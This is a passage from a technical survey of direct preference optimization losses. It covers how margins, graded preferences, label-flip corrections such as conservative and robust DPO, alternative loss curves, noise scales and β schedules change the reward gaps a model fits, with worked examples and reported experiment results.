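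Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews and compared the reward each method earned at a given KL divergence. ODPO produced between 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs, depending on the amount of data. When f is the identity and the reward is the classifier's score, an offset only rescales β in the ideal case, so it couldn't improve the best achievable trade-off. ODPO's advantage would have to come from limited data, where the scores provide information the labels lack about which gaps should be large.

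A curved f breaks this connection. Suppose f is the square root and three responses have scores of 3, 2 and 1. The offset is α for each neighboring pair and 1.41α for the outer pair, but the outer offset would have to be 2α for the sum around the triangle to be zero.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) trained its reward model with a margin equal to the absolute difference between two responses' annotated scores. If the higher-scoring response always wins, this is ODPO with the identity function. If raters sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response, the absolute value means the margin is subtracted from the reward of whichever response they chose, and the offset can no longer be written as a difference between two numbers, one for each response.

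### A grade is part of the outcome

Meta's raters decide on the winner and the grade together, so their grades differ from scores that exist before the comparison. A choice model therefore has to give the probability of each combination of winner and grade. Statisticians use an ordinal likelihood for this, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compares it with the usual margin loss.

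In an ordinal model, the rater again perceives the true gap plus noise, and cutpoints divide the scale of perceived differences into grades. For example, the grade might be "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 1.5 in either direction and "slightly better" when it is smaller. If response a is truly better than response b by 1 and the noise is logistic, 38% of raters grade a "much better", 35% grade a "slightly better", 19% grade b "slightly better" and 8% grade b "much better".

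The probability that a is slightly better is σ(Δ) − σ(Δ − 1.5). For a single record with this grade, the loss is lowest at a gap of Δ = 0.75, halfway between the cutpoints, and rises if the gap grows further. A margin loss would instead use −log σ(Δ) or −log σ(Δ − γ), which keep falling as the gap grows, so a grade of "slightly better" can shrink the gradient that widens the gap but never reverse its sign.

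The paper calls losses of this kind margin-exceedance surrogates, where an exceedance event is a perceived difference larger than some threshold. For a threshold of 1.5, σ(Δ − 1.5) is the probability that a rater rates *a* as much better, so the surrogate is right for the top grade. For any lower grade, it omits the upper cutpoint. The paper says that it does not equate the grades with exceedance events and that its losses are not normalized likelihoods.

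The four percentages above show how much the choice matters when the true gap is 1.

| Method | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinal likelihood with the correct cutpoints | 1.00 |
| DPO on all pairs, ignoring grades | 1.00 |
| DPO on "much better" pairs only | 1.60 |
| Margin loss with margins of 0 and 1.5 | 1.63 |

Ignoring the grades is safe here, but the ordinal likelihood adds precision. With known cutpoints, each graded record carries about as much information about the gap as 1.5 ungraded ones. The third row resembles the practice for Llama 3. Keeping only strong preferences has the same effect as discarding Rao-Kupper ties, so removing the margin did not by itself stop the gaps from being inflated.

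An exact likelihood also has to account for missing records. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* dropped comparisons that raters had called ties from its training data. This removed about 6% of the comparisons in HelpSteer3, a dataset of graded human preferences, and 22% of those in its predecessor, HelpSteer2. Those ties would be needed to estimate the cutpoints near zero.

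Some evidence suggests that grades carry information. The paper withheld one rater's judgment at a time and looked at pairs on which the remaining raters agreed. The withheld rater chose the same response 96.4% of the time when the others' average grade was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. This supports using the grades, but not the assumption that successive grades are equally far apart. It also doesn't show whether a stronger grade reflects a larger difference in quality or a less noisy comparison.

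That ambiguity affects whether the margin is measured in units of reward or units of noise. Suppose the noise on a vague prompt has twice the usual scale. For a reward gap of Δ, the noisy gap exceeds a threshold of 1 unit of reward with probability σ((Δ − 1)/2), which is 50% when Δ = 1. If the threshold is 1 unit of noise, it equals 2 units of reward, and the probability is σ(Δ/2 − 1), or 38% for the same gap. The paper tests both forms with a noise scale learned for each prompt, and its results do not settle which is better.

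### A lemma that fits the tie model

Zhou and colleagues observe that margins had no formal justification and offer one within their framework of proper losses. They show in a lemma that a proper loss stays proper when a constant is added to one of its two partial losses. The constant raises the expected penalty by the same amount whatever the forecast, so an honest forecast still minimizes that penalty.

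When the gap and the forecast are linked in the paper's standard way, the added constant shifts the sigmoid, so one partial loss becomes −log σ(Δ − γ). In the accompanying choice model, *a* wins clearly with probability σ(Δ − γ), which is Rao and Kupper's formula. Zhou and colleagues accordingly require γ ≥ 0 so that the probabilities of the two clear wins sum to at most one.

The lemma and actual training differ in the other partial loss. In the lemma, this loss applies whenever a does not clearly win, including ties, and equals −log σ(γ − Δ) plus a constant. Training on preference pairs instead uses −log σ(−Δ − γ) when b wins and has no term for ties.

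When ties are recorded, the lemma's loss recovers the correct gap. In the example where 40% pick a, 17% pick b and 43% declare a tie, it gives a gap of 0.58 in favor of a, whether we use it to predict wins for a or wins for b. In a forced choice where 70% pick a, the result depends on this arbitrary choice. Predicting wins for a gives a gap of 1.85 in favor of a, while predicting wins for b gives a gap of 0.15 in favor of b, the less popular response. The ordinary margin loss avoids this inconsistency because it treats the two responses alike, but it fits the inflated gap of 1.43, which the lemma does not justify.

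The margin also conflicts with the paper's own axiom that raters never abstain between two copies of the same response. Under that axiom each copy must win half the time, so the choice curve F has to satisfy F(0) = 1/2. With a margin of 1, F(0) is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and raters would abstain 46% of the time. The theorem allows choice probabilities that sum to less than one, but the axiom rules out every curve with F(0) below one half. The axiom seems more at fault than the margin, since a rater shown the same text twice has good reason to call it a tie.

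### What sets the size of an adaptive margin

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their lemma can also support, to some extent, methods that replace the constant margin with a function. This depends on the function's inputs. A margin that depends only on the prompt is still fixed before the rater chooses. Each prompt then has its own implied link, and within a prompt the margin has the same problems as a constant one.

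A margin may instead depend on the pair but not on which response is better, for example on the size of the difference between the two responses' scores. Pairs with the same preference rate but different margins then get different reward gaps. If raters favor one response 70% of the time in each of three pairs, with margins of 0, 1 and 2, the fitted reward gaps are 0.85, 1.43 and 2.31. That could be reasonable if the scores contain information about quality that the choices lack, but the loss then combines two sources of evidence without modeling the errors in either.

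Other methods set the margin from the model's own output instead of outside scores. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) explores margins that change with the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human grades. The lemma doesn't apply to them, because the model can change its margin by changing its forecast.

Implementation details matter more in this case. Suppose the margin is half the current gap. If the software treats the margin as a fixed number in each update, a 70% preference settles at a gap of 1.13. If the software also differentiates through the margin, the fitted gap is zero, as it is for every preference weaker than 75%. This happens because a wider gap raises the margin, which increases the loss on records that contradict the majority preference. For these weaker preferences, that increase outweighs the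 reduction in loss on the other records.

A loss can also use score differences as targets rather than margins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists REBEL among the direct alignment methods that use reward margins, but REBEL's squared loss trains the fitted gap to match the score difference. If the winner scores 1 point higher, a fitted gap of 3 therefore has the same loss as a gap of −1. Under a margin loss, the gap of 3 always has a lower loss than the gap of −1 on that record.

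## What do label smoothing and noise corrections assume about mistakes?

Under Bradley-Terry, raters make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality between two responses grows. Real raters also misread questions, click the wrong button and stop paying attention, and these mistakes may be almost as common when the better response is obvious as when it isn't. Label smoothing and noise corrections allow for such mistakes, but they change the learned reward gaps in opposite directions.

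### Mistakes at a constant rate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so this corresponds to a flip rate ε of 5%, and even the clearest preference appears in only 95% of labels. Psychologists include the same kind of error in models of perception and call it a lapse. Economists call it a tremble, as if the person's hand had slipped while reaching for the option they wanted.

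Combined with Bradley-Terry, a constant flip rate gives

P(label favors a over b) = (1 − ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·σ(−Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ),

where Δ is the true reward gap. The curve still passes through one half at Δ = 0, but it levels off at ε and 1 − ε instead of 0 and 1. Each response keeps a single reward, and the flip rate doesn't depend on which response wins, so this is a coherent model of choice.

After the flips, the recorded labels no longer fit Bradley-Terry. With ε = 0.1, the three pairs of replies to the student would have recorded rates of 68%, 68% and 80% instead of 73%, 73% and 88%. The log-odds are then 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. Bradley-Terry requires the first two to add up to the third, but they add up to 1.55. No reward in DPO can therefore fit all three recorded rates, although one fits the raters' preferences before the flips exactly.

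In some tremble models, the rater always prefers the better response and errs only by trembling. Every pair of unequal responses then gets the same split, such as 90 to 10, so the choices show how the responses rank but not how much better one response is than another.

### Three losses, one preference

Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It gives weight 1 − ε to the recorded label and weight ε to its reverse. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced robust DPO, which subtracts the reversed label's loss and rescales. A third option is to put the formula for flipped labels directly into the likelihood:

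−log[(1 − ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·σ(−Δ)].

This is a mixture likelihood because it mixes the probabilities of a correct and a flipped label. Copas published a version for binary data in 1988.

Suppose 90% of raters truly prefer response a to response b, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. If 10% of labels are then flipped, the share favoring a is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The table shows the gap each loss recovers from unlimited labels, and how much the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a over b at β = 0.5.

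| Loss | Fitted gap | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.52 | × 21 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.13 | × 9.6 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | × 81 |
| Mixture likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | × 81 |

The true preference of 90% is 40 percentage points above an even split. Flips multiply that distance by 1 − 2ε, or 0.8, leaving 32 points and an observed preference of 82%. Conservative DPO multiplies by 0.8 again, giving a target of 50 + 25.6 = 75.6%, which is further from the true preference than DPO's 82%. Robust DPO divides by 0.8 and recovers 90%. The mixture likelihood fits the observed 82% directly by finding the gap at which flipped Bradley-Terry labels would produce it.

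The link test gives the same result in general. Robust DPO and the mixture likelihood both have ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ) as their implied link, which is the flipped-label model. Conservative DPO's implied link is

p = (σ(Δ) − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, this describes raters who pick the better response 79% of the time at a gap of 1 and every time at a gap of 2.2. They make fewer mistakes than Bradley-Terry raters, although smoothing was meant to allow for more mistakes.

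Chowdhury and colleagues derive the conservative loss as an upper bound on the mixture loss. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the conservative loss can't be smaller than the mixture loss. But a bound can reach its minimum at a different gap from the loss it bounds, which is why the conservative loss recovers a gap of 1.13 and the mixture loss a gap of 2.20 from the same labels.

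### When each pair has one label

The case for smoothing is better when each pair has a single label, as most do. DPO's loss then has no minimum, but conservative DPO's has one at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, so training has a finite target. (IPO's squared loss, which its designers proposed as a cure for the same overconfidence, also has one.)

That target makes sense as a belief about which response is better. If raters always know the better response, each response is equally likely to be better beforehand, and one label in ten is flipped, then the recorded winner is better with probability 90%. This matches the target, since σ(2.2) ≈ 0.9. But more labels should change this belief. If ten raters agreed about the same pair, we would be nearly certain, yet conservative DPO's target would still be 2.2.

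Robust DPO has the opposite problem, because its loss on a single label has no lower bound. With ε = 0.1, the loss is −1.25 at a gap of 10 and −2.5 at a gap of 20. The mixture loss on a single label also keeps falling as the gap widens, but it levels off towards −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11, so widening an already large gap lowers it very little.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the recorded winner up relative to the loser when ε = 0.1. The push depends only on the current gap, so the four columns of numbers apply to any pair. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

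| Current gap | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Mixture likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the conservative push is always DPO's minus ε, and the robust push is always DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε). Robust DPO therefore pushes harder than DPO in the right direction on correct labels and in the wrong direction on flipped ones, and relies on correct labels being more numerous. By contrast, when the model strongly contradicts a label, the mixture likelihood treats the label as a probable flip and gives it little weight. This protects a good model from flipped labels, but it also makes a badly mistaken model slow to learn from correct ones.

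### An unbiased loss and a consistent estimate

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the conservative and mixture losses are biased. Of the three losses, only robust DPO equals the DPO loss on the clean label when averaged over random flips. They also point out that the log-odds of the flipped labels differ from those of the clean labels.

The objection identifies a real defect in the conservative loss but not in the mixture, because a loss only needs to have its minimum at the true gap. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the truth as data accumulate, and a loss can achieve this without matching the clean loss in value. In the example above, the average mixture loss at the true gap is 0.47 and the clean DPO loss is 0.33, but both are lowest at 2.20. The log-odds of the flipped labels should differ from those of the clean ones, since the rates are 82% and 90%. The mixture models this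 difference as the result of flips and uses the clean preference to train the policy.

Unbiasedness can even reduce precision. Suppose half of the pairs have a reward gap of θ and half have a gap of 5θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is 1 and 10% of labels are flipped, robust DPO needs about 3.7 times as many labels as the mixture likelihood to estimate θ equally well in large samples. The pairs with a gap of 5 provide little information about θ because nearly everyone agrees on them. Flipped labels among these pairs still add a lot of noise to robust DPO's estimate, whereas the mixture likelihood gives them less weight.

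Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's error shrinks at the usual rate as labels accumulate, provided that the policies are log-linear in fixed features, the flip rate is known and the data are varied enough. A flip rate of ε raises the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

### Nobody hands the developer a flip rate

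Both consistent corrections depend on ε, and setting it too high seriously distorts the estimated gap. If no labels are flipped and 80% of raters prefer a response, robust DPO with ε = 0.1 gives a gap of 1.95 instead of 1.39. If 90% prefer it, the correction treats all of the disagreement as flips, so no finite gap is large enough.

The rate at which raters disagree is not enough to determine ε. *ROPO* (2024) cites reports of 20–40% noise in preference data, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. Two raters who agree on 65% of pairs could be Bradley-Terry raters who judge pairs with a reward gap of 1.2 and make no mistakes, or they could be certain about every pair and have 23% of their labels flipped. DPO already accounts for the disagreement in the first case, so a developer who set ε to 0.23 there would count it twice.

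Pairs with an obvious winner are more useful for estimating the flip rate. If one response is gibberish, Bradley-Terry predicts almost no disagreement, so the observed rate of disagreement approximates the flip rate. Psychologists similarly use very easy trials to measure lapses. Chowdhury and colleagues instead recommend choosing ε by cross-validation, which works best with some clean labels.

### Careless raters and difficult pairs

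A single flip rate treats a careful rater and a careless one alike. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater k a reliability η_k, the probability that their label matches the clean preference. They fit the mixture likelihood by alternating between two steps. For a label to which the current model gives probability p, they compute the probability that it is correct,

w = p·η_k / [p·η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)].

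They then train on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w, and reset η_k to the rater's average w.

Conservative DPO is equivalent to this procedure with w fixed at its starting value. Before training, p is one half for every pair, so a rater with 90% reliability gets w = 0.9, and the loss is exactly conservative DPO with ε = 0.1. As the model learns, w in the mixture rises to 0.99 for a label the model gives a probability of 90% and falls to 0.5 for one it gives 10%.

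Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers each rater's reliability if the model's choice probabilities are already correct. This is a strong assumption when the purpose is to learn those probabilities. A rater whose tastes differ from the majority's will also look unreliable. Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 from applying the method to DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO. The IPO version replaces the squared loss with a logistic choice probability, so it becomes a rescaled DPO and loses IPO's straight-line link. They acknowledge that the converted objective can differ from the original for losses that are not likelihoods.

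Some pairs are also harder to judge than others. Long answers, for example, tire raters, which may lead to more errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets ε vary by pair and predicts it with a logistic regression on the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths, along with similar measures of how improbable the text is and how large the implicit rewards are. Swapping the two responses changes none of these inputs, so the predicted flip rate cannot depend on which one won, and the method passes the timing test.

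Flipped labels are hard to tell from close preferences. If 82% of labels favor one response, the true preference could be 90% with 10% of labels flipped, 82% with none flipped, or 100% with 18% flipped. If the flip rate ε is the same for all pairs, it can be estimated from pairs with a clear preference. If ε may depend on the size of the implicit reward gap, as it does here, a change in the flip rate can look the same as a change in the choice curve. Xu and colleagues promise consistency only when the flip rate estimates are accurate.

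Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own reliability weight. A weight of 1 means that the label is trustworthy, 0.5 that it is uninformative, and 0 that it is reversed. With so many weights, the model could fit any set of labels, so a penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1. Only labels that clearly conflict with the model's predictions get a lower weight.

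They also prove a limit on what any such method can do. Suppose we know the true reward gap d between two responses and see one label, which we initially think is equally likely to be flipped or clean. The best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. If flips are rare, the evidence has to be stronger. With 10% flips, a label against a response that 73% of people prefer (a gap of 1) has only a 23% chance of being a flip. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n, or 10 for 20,000 comparisons, and most gaps in preference data are much smaller.

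### Names that do not match formulas

When comparing results, it helps to check the formula behind each name. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints the conservative formula under the name rDPO and attributes it to Chowdhury and colleagues, so its theorem about rDPO is about label smoothing. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) prints a correction that subtracts a loss from itself, so it reduces to the uncorrected loss. The paper describes swapping the two responses, which suggests that the formula is a misprint.

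The abbreviation cDPO is ambiguous too. *C2-DPO* (2025) writes Mitchell's method as CDPO, which also stands for Causal Direct Preference Optimization, an unrelated method for removing the influence of factors such as topic and style.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several methods with DPO on ordinary preference data, using three models and seven sets of prompts. Conservative DPO beat DPO in three of the 21 combinations, with an average win rate of 46.1%. The method listed as rDPO beat DPO in seven, with an average of 48.7%. It is unclear whether this method is a noise correction or a length penalty, because the paper attributes it to Park and colleagues, whose length penalty has a similar name, R-DPO.

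### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels, then used them to train GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews. A sentiment classifier gave the trained models average scores of 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO. The robust DPO score matched that of DPO trained on clean labels. The researchers did not test the mixture likelihood.

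The setup favors a loss that keeps widening gaps, as robust DPO does. Before the flips, the review with the higher classifier score won every comparison, as in a pure tremble model, so no gap was too large. Conservative DPO with the true flip rate would do badly because it would turn an observed 60% into a target of 52%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.08. On real dialogue data with an unknown flip rate, robust DPO with ε = 0.1 improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

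Luo and colleagues tested the mixture in simulations with known rewards and flip rates of 10–40%. They chose each method's settings using the same clean validation labels. When flips were random, the average error in the estimated reward, relative to the true reward's size, was 0.63 for DPO, 0.67 for conservative DPO, 0.41 for robust DPO, 0.39 for the mixture and 0.38 for reliability weighting. So the mixture's supposed bias did no harm, and smoothing was worse than no correction. With no flips, DPO's error was 0.16, while methods that assumed a positive flip rate did worse, with errors of 0.31 for the mixture and 0.45 for robust DPO.

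In these simulations, random flips mainly shrank the estimated rewards, which a developer could partly offset with a smaller β. Flips that depended on an irrelevant feature of the responses did more harm. When that feature had a skewed distribution, they also changed which responses DPO preferred, and at a flip rate of 40% no method recovered the right direction.

In October 2026, the same researchers reported training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and set the noise rate in conservative and robust DPO to the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model and averaged over three runs.

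| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO lost 4 to 7 points with each additional 10% of flips, far less than the 30% drop that *ROPO* cites from earlier work. The order of the first three methods matches the calculation from the 82% preference. These three methods differed by about one point or less after one pass through the data, so the gaps in the table appeared only in the second pass.

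Conservative DPO nevertheless ranked unflipped test pairs most accurately, at 66.2% on average across the three flip rates, compared with 65.2% for DPO and 64.6% for robust DPO. Smoothing seems to have preserved the order of responses while keeping the gaps small, so the policy changed less. Win rates in this experiment may partly reflect how far each method moved the policy at the β of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues used throughout.

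The last two rows are hard to explain as noise correction alone. PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, mixes three losses for each pair, which treat the label as correct, the label as flipped, and the pair as a tie. The current reward gap determines the proportions. PLC-DPO beat DPO even without added flips, and adding flips didn't hurt its performance. But Luo and colleagues found that flipped pairs received no more than their share of its corrections. One possible reason is that PLC-DPO measures each gap against the running average, so a pair can look flipped just because its winner leads by less than usual. Reliability weighting targeted flipped pairs more accurately, with 26–51% of its total correction falling on them. Its win rates were about the same, however, so finding the flips apparently didn't produce the high win rates.

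The original UltraFeedback labels already contain errors, and both methods may have corrected some of them. But when no flips were added, both ranked test pairs less accurately than DPO, and reliability weighting would also raise win rates by widening the fitted gap between responses. It reduces a label's weight only if the label contradicts the model, so the weight depends on which response won, and the method fails the timing test. If 80% of Bradley-Terry raters prefer a response, no labels are flipped, and the model has learned enough to reduce the dissenting labels' weight to 0.9, the fitted gap grows from 1.39 to 2.20. At a weight of 0.6, it grows without limit. In the language-model experiment, weights could fall as low as 0.54, a setting that Luo and colleagues' consistency theorems do not cover.

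## What do new loss curves, pair weights and added likelihood terms change?

Researchers have also replaced DPO's logistic curve, rescaled or reweighted pairs, and added terms to keep the winning response's probability from falling. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that under a new curve the best policy still maximizes a reward minus the KL penalty. That reward is the one that minimizes the new loss on the comparisons, so it depends on the curve.

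### A squared loss for one-sided labels

When every recorded label favors response a over response b, DPO sets no limit on the gap between their implicit rewards, so the optimal policy never writes b, whatever β is. One-sided labels are common in small samples. If 80% of raters prefer a, three labels all match 52% of the time, and a single label is always one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO (identity preference optimization) to limit the gap. They suggest that the older two-stage method is less affected because its reward model usually underfits such data, which keeps the rewards finite.

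IPO replaces the logistic loss with (Δ − 1/2)². The implied-link formula then gives

p/(1 − p) = (1/2 + Δ)/(1/2 − Δ), or p = 1/2 + Δ.

A 73% preference produces a gap of 0.23, and a unanimous preference produces a gap of 0.5. If the reference policy generates two responses equally often, the trained policy generates the response everyone prefers 73% of the time at β = 0.5 and 52% at β = 5. DPO's ideal policy would generate it every time at either β.

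*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting the same target of 1/2 for every pair. This holds when each pair has one label. With repeated labels, each label pulls the gap toward 1/2 or −1/2, so the average target is p − 1/2, where p is the fraction of labels that favor the first response.

The straight line is implausible as a description of raters. If 80% prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, it implies that 110% prefer a to c. But IPO can also be justified without a choice model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution, the loss is lowest for the policy that maximizes its average win rate against that distribution minus the KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same target, with the win rate measured against responses from the reference policy.

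Suppose the polite, blunt and rude replies are equally common in the data. If a reply compared with itself counts as half a win, they win 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. IPO therefore fits gaps of 0.20 between polite and blunt, 0.20 between blunt and rude, and 0.41 between polite and rude. The first two gaps sum to the third, apart from rounding, even though the straight-line gaps for the separate pairs, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.38, do not add up this way.

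The drawback is that the target depends on which responses are compared. If nearly all the other responses are blunt, the polite reply leads the blunt one by 0.23. If nearly all are rude, it leads by 0.15. The raters are the same in both cases, and DPO would recover a gap of 1 from either dataset.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prefer win rates partly because log-odds rise so steeply near unanimity. A rise from 99% to 99.6% adds as much log-odds as a rise from 50% to 73%. In one of their examples, IPO favored the response with the highest average win rate, 69%, while DPO favored one that averaged 50% but beat one opponent 99% of the time. With unlimited data and equally common pairs, DPO also ranks responses by average win rate, so the curve alone can't explain this result. Limited sampling or incomplete training is a more likely cause.

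### Other curves

The table compares the gaps that five losses fit to a single pair, given unlimited labels.

| Loss | 60% prefer a | 73% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 4.60 | no limit |
| Savage, σ(−Δ)² | 0.41 | 1.00 | 4.60 | no limit |
| Exponential, e^(−Δ) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.30 | no limit |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

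The Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues list as a possible new alignment loss, has the same link as DPO. It never exceeds 1, so a badly misranked record has little influence. At a gap of −4, it pushes the recorded winner up with a strength of 0.03, compared with 0.98 for DPO. The Savage loss is also non-convex, which supports the view of Zhou and colleagues that preference losses need not be convex.

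The hinge loss discards the strength of a preference, and it may also fail to determine the relative scores of three responses. Suppose raters prefer a polite reply to a blunt one 60% of the time, the blunt reply to a rude one 60% of the time, and the polite reply to the rude one 69% of the time, which is what Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two rates. If raters compare each pair equally often, minimizing the hinge loss sets the gap between the polite and rude scores to 1, but the loss is the same wherever the blunt reply's score falls between them.

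Early in training, the smooth loss curves behave alike. Tang and colleagues show that when the gap is near zero, each resembles a squared loss with a rescaled β. For example, DPO at β starts out like IPO at β/4 in IPO's original scaling. In Tang and colleagues' summarization experiments, models trained with the different losses reached similar peak quality at similar KL divergence, but the best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most others.

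### A noise scale for each prompt

Raters may be less consistent on vague prompts than on clear ones. A heteroskedastic Bradley-Terry model, meaning one whose noise varies, gives each prompt its own scale τ(x):

P(a beats b) = σ((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/τ(x)).

DPO's policy therefore stays closer to the reference on noisy prompts. A developer who knew τ(x) could recover the rewards themselves by dividing the implicit gap by τ(x) inside the loss.

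Binary choice probabilities depend only on the reward gap divided by τ(x), so they can't determine τ(x) itself. A 73% preference fits a reward gap of 1 with τ = 1, or a gap of 3 with τ = 3. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 7 in the first case and about 400 in the second.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* proves when known margins would resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that each comparison on a prompt has the score

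t = (r(winner) − r(loser) − c)/τ,

where c is a known margin in units of reward. The scores determine τ and every compared reward gap if and only if no function h, with one number per response, satisfies c = h(winner) − h(loser) for all the comparisons.

If such an h exists, multiplying τ by any positive k and replacing r with k·r + (1 − k)·h leaves every score unchanged. If none exists, the rewards cancel around some cycle of comparisons but the margins don't. For example, suppose responses a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0, τ is 2, and every margin is 1. The scores are 0 for a over b, 0 for b over c, and 0.5 for a over c. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third gives −0.5, which must equal −(1 + 1 − 1)/τ, so the scores determine that τ = 2. If the margins for these pairs were instead 1, 1 and 2, all three scores would be 0 for any τ.

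The theorem assumes exact scores, which preference labels don't provide, and requires suitable sets of comparisons on the same prompt. The paper found that, excluding comparisons of a response with itself, none of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 met the margin condition.

Its practical method therefore pools information across prompts. It trains five pilot policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and uses each to compute implicit gaps on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. The network tends to give a smaller scale where the pilot's gap exceeds the margin and a larger one where it falls short. That could reflect noisy raters, but also difficult tasks or errors in the pilots. The paper proves that, without length normalization, variation in response length alone can produce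 different scales.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method won 65.3% of comparisons against DPO, as scored by a reward model. With a constant scale, it won 56.6%. These single-seed results suggest that varying the scale helps training, but they don't show that the scale measures rater noise.

### Changing β during training

A developer can also vary β directly. It may differ between prompts, which only changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy, but it can't vary freely among pairs of responses to one prompt. Suppose the true gaps between responses A and B, B and C, and A and C are 1, 1 and 2, and the corresponding values of β are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The differences in log-ratio would then all have to be 2, but the first two must add up to the third, and they sum to 4.

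*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets one β for each batch. DPO's updates shrink as the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses grows, so the method lowers β when the batch's average gap is above a chosen level and raises it when the gap is below that level.

Under this rule, β generally would not settle in the ideal case, where the policy fully refits the data after each change to β. The average lead would then not depend on β. For a 73% preference it would always be 0.46, since 73% of records show a lead of 1 and 27% a lead of −1. If the chosen level were below 0.46, β would shrink toward zero and the policy would move ever further from the reference. If it were higher, β would grow until the policy returned to the reference. Qu and colleagues prove that β tracks its moving target, but their analysis takes the path of the log-ratios as given, so it doesn't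 rule out this drift. The final β, and so the strength of the KL penalty, therefore depends on when training stops.

Llama3-8B trained with the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2% for DPO and 19.1–20.3% for predetermined β schedules. The earlier β-DPO, which also adjusts β during training, reached 16.6%.

### Weights on pairs

If raters follow Bradley-Terry and the policy can express their reward, the policy can fit the best reward gap for every pair at once, so pair weights set before the rater chooses don't change the target. They affect only how precisely we can estimate it from a finite dataset.

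When no reward fits all the pairs, weights can change the ranking. In the earlier example with a typo, DPO ranked the short answer first although most raters preferred the detailed one. If the developer gives the detailed-short comparison more than 3.5 times the weight of each of the other comparisons, DPO ranks the detailed answer first. Here, choosing the weights is part of deciding which disagreements matter.

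Weights that depend on the winner's current lead change the link even for a single pair. Let w(Δ) be the weight on a record whose winner leads by Δ, and suppose the software treats it as a fixed number in each update. Training then settles where

log(p/(1 − p)) = Δ + log(w(−Δ)/w(Δ)).

Setting w = σ(−Δ) gives more weight to records the model gets wrong. The right side becomes 2Δ, so every fitted gap is half the true one. Setting w = σ(Δ) gives more weight to records the model already agrees with, and the right side becomes zero. No finite gap then satisfies the equation unless raters are evenly split, and even a slight majority pushes the gap up without limit. A weight that depends only on the size of the gap is the same for both outcomes, so the link stays logistic.

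### When the winner becomes less likely

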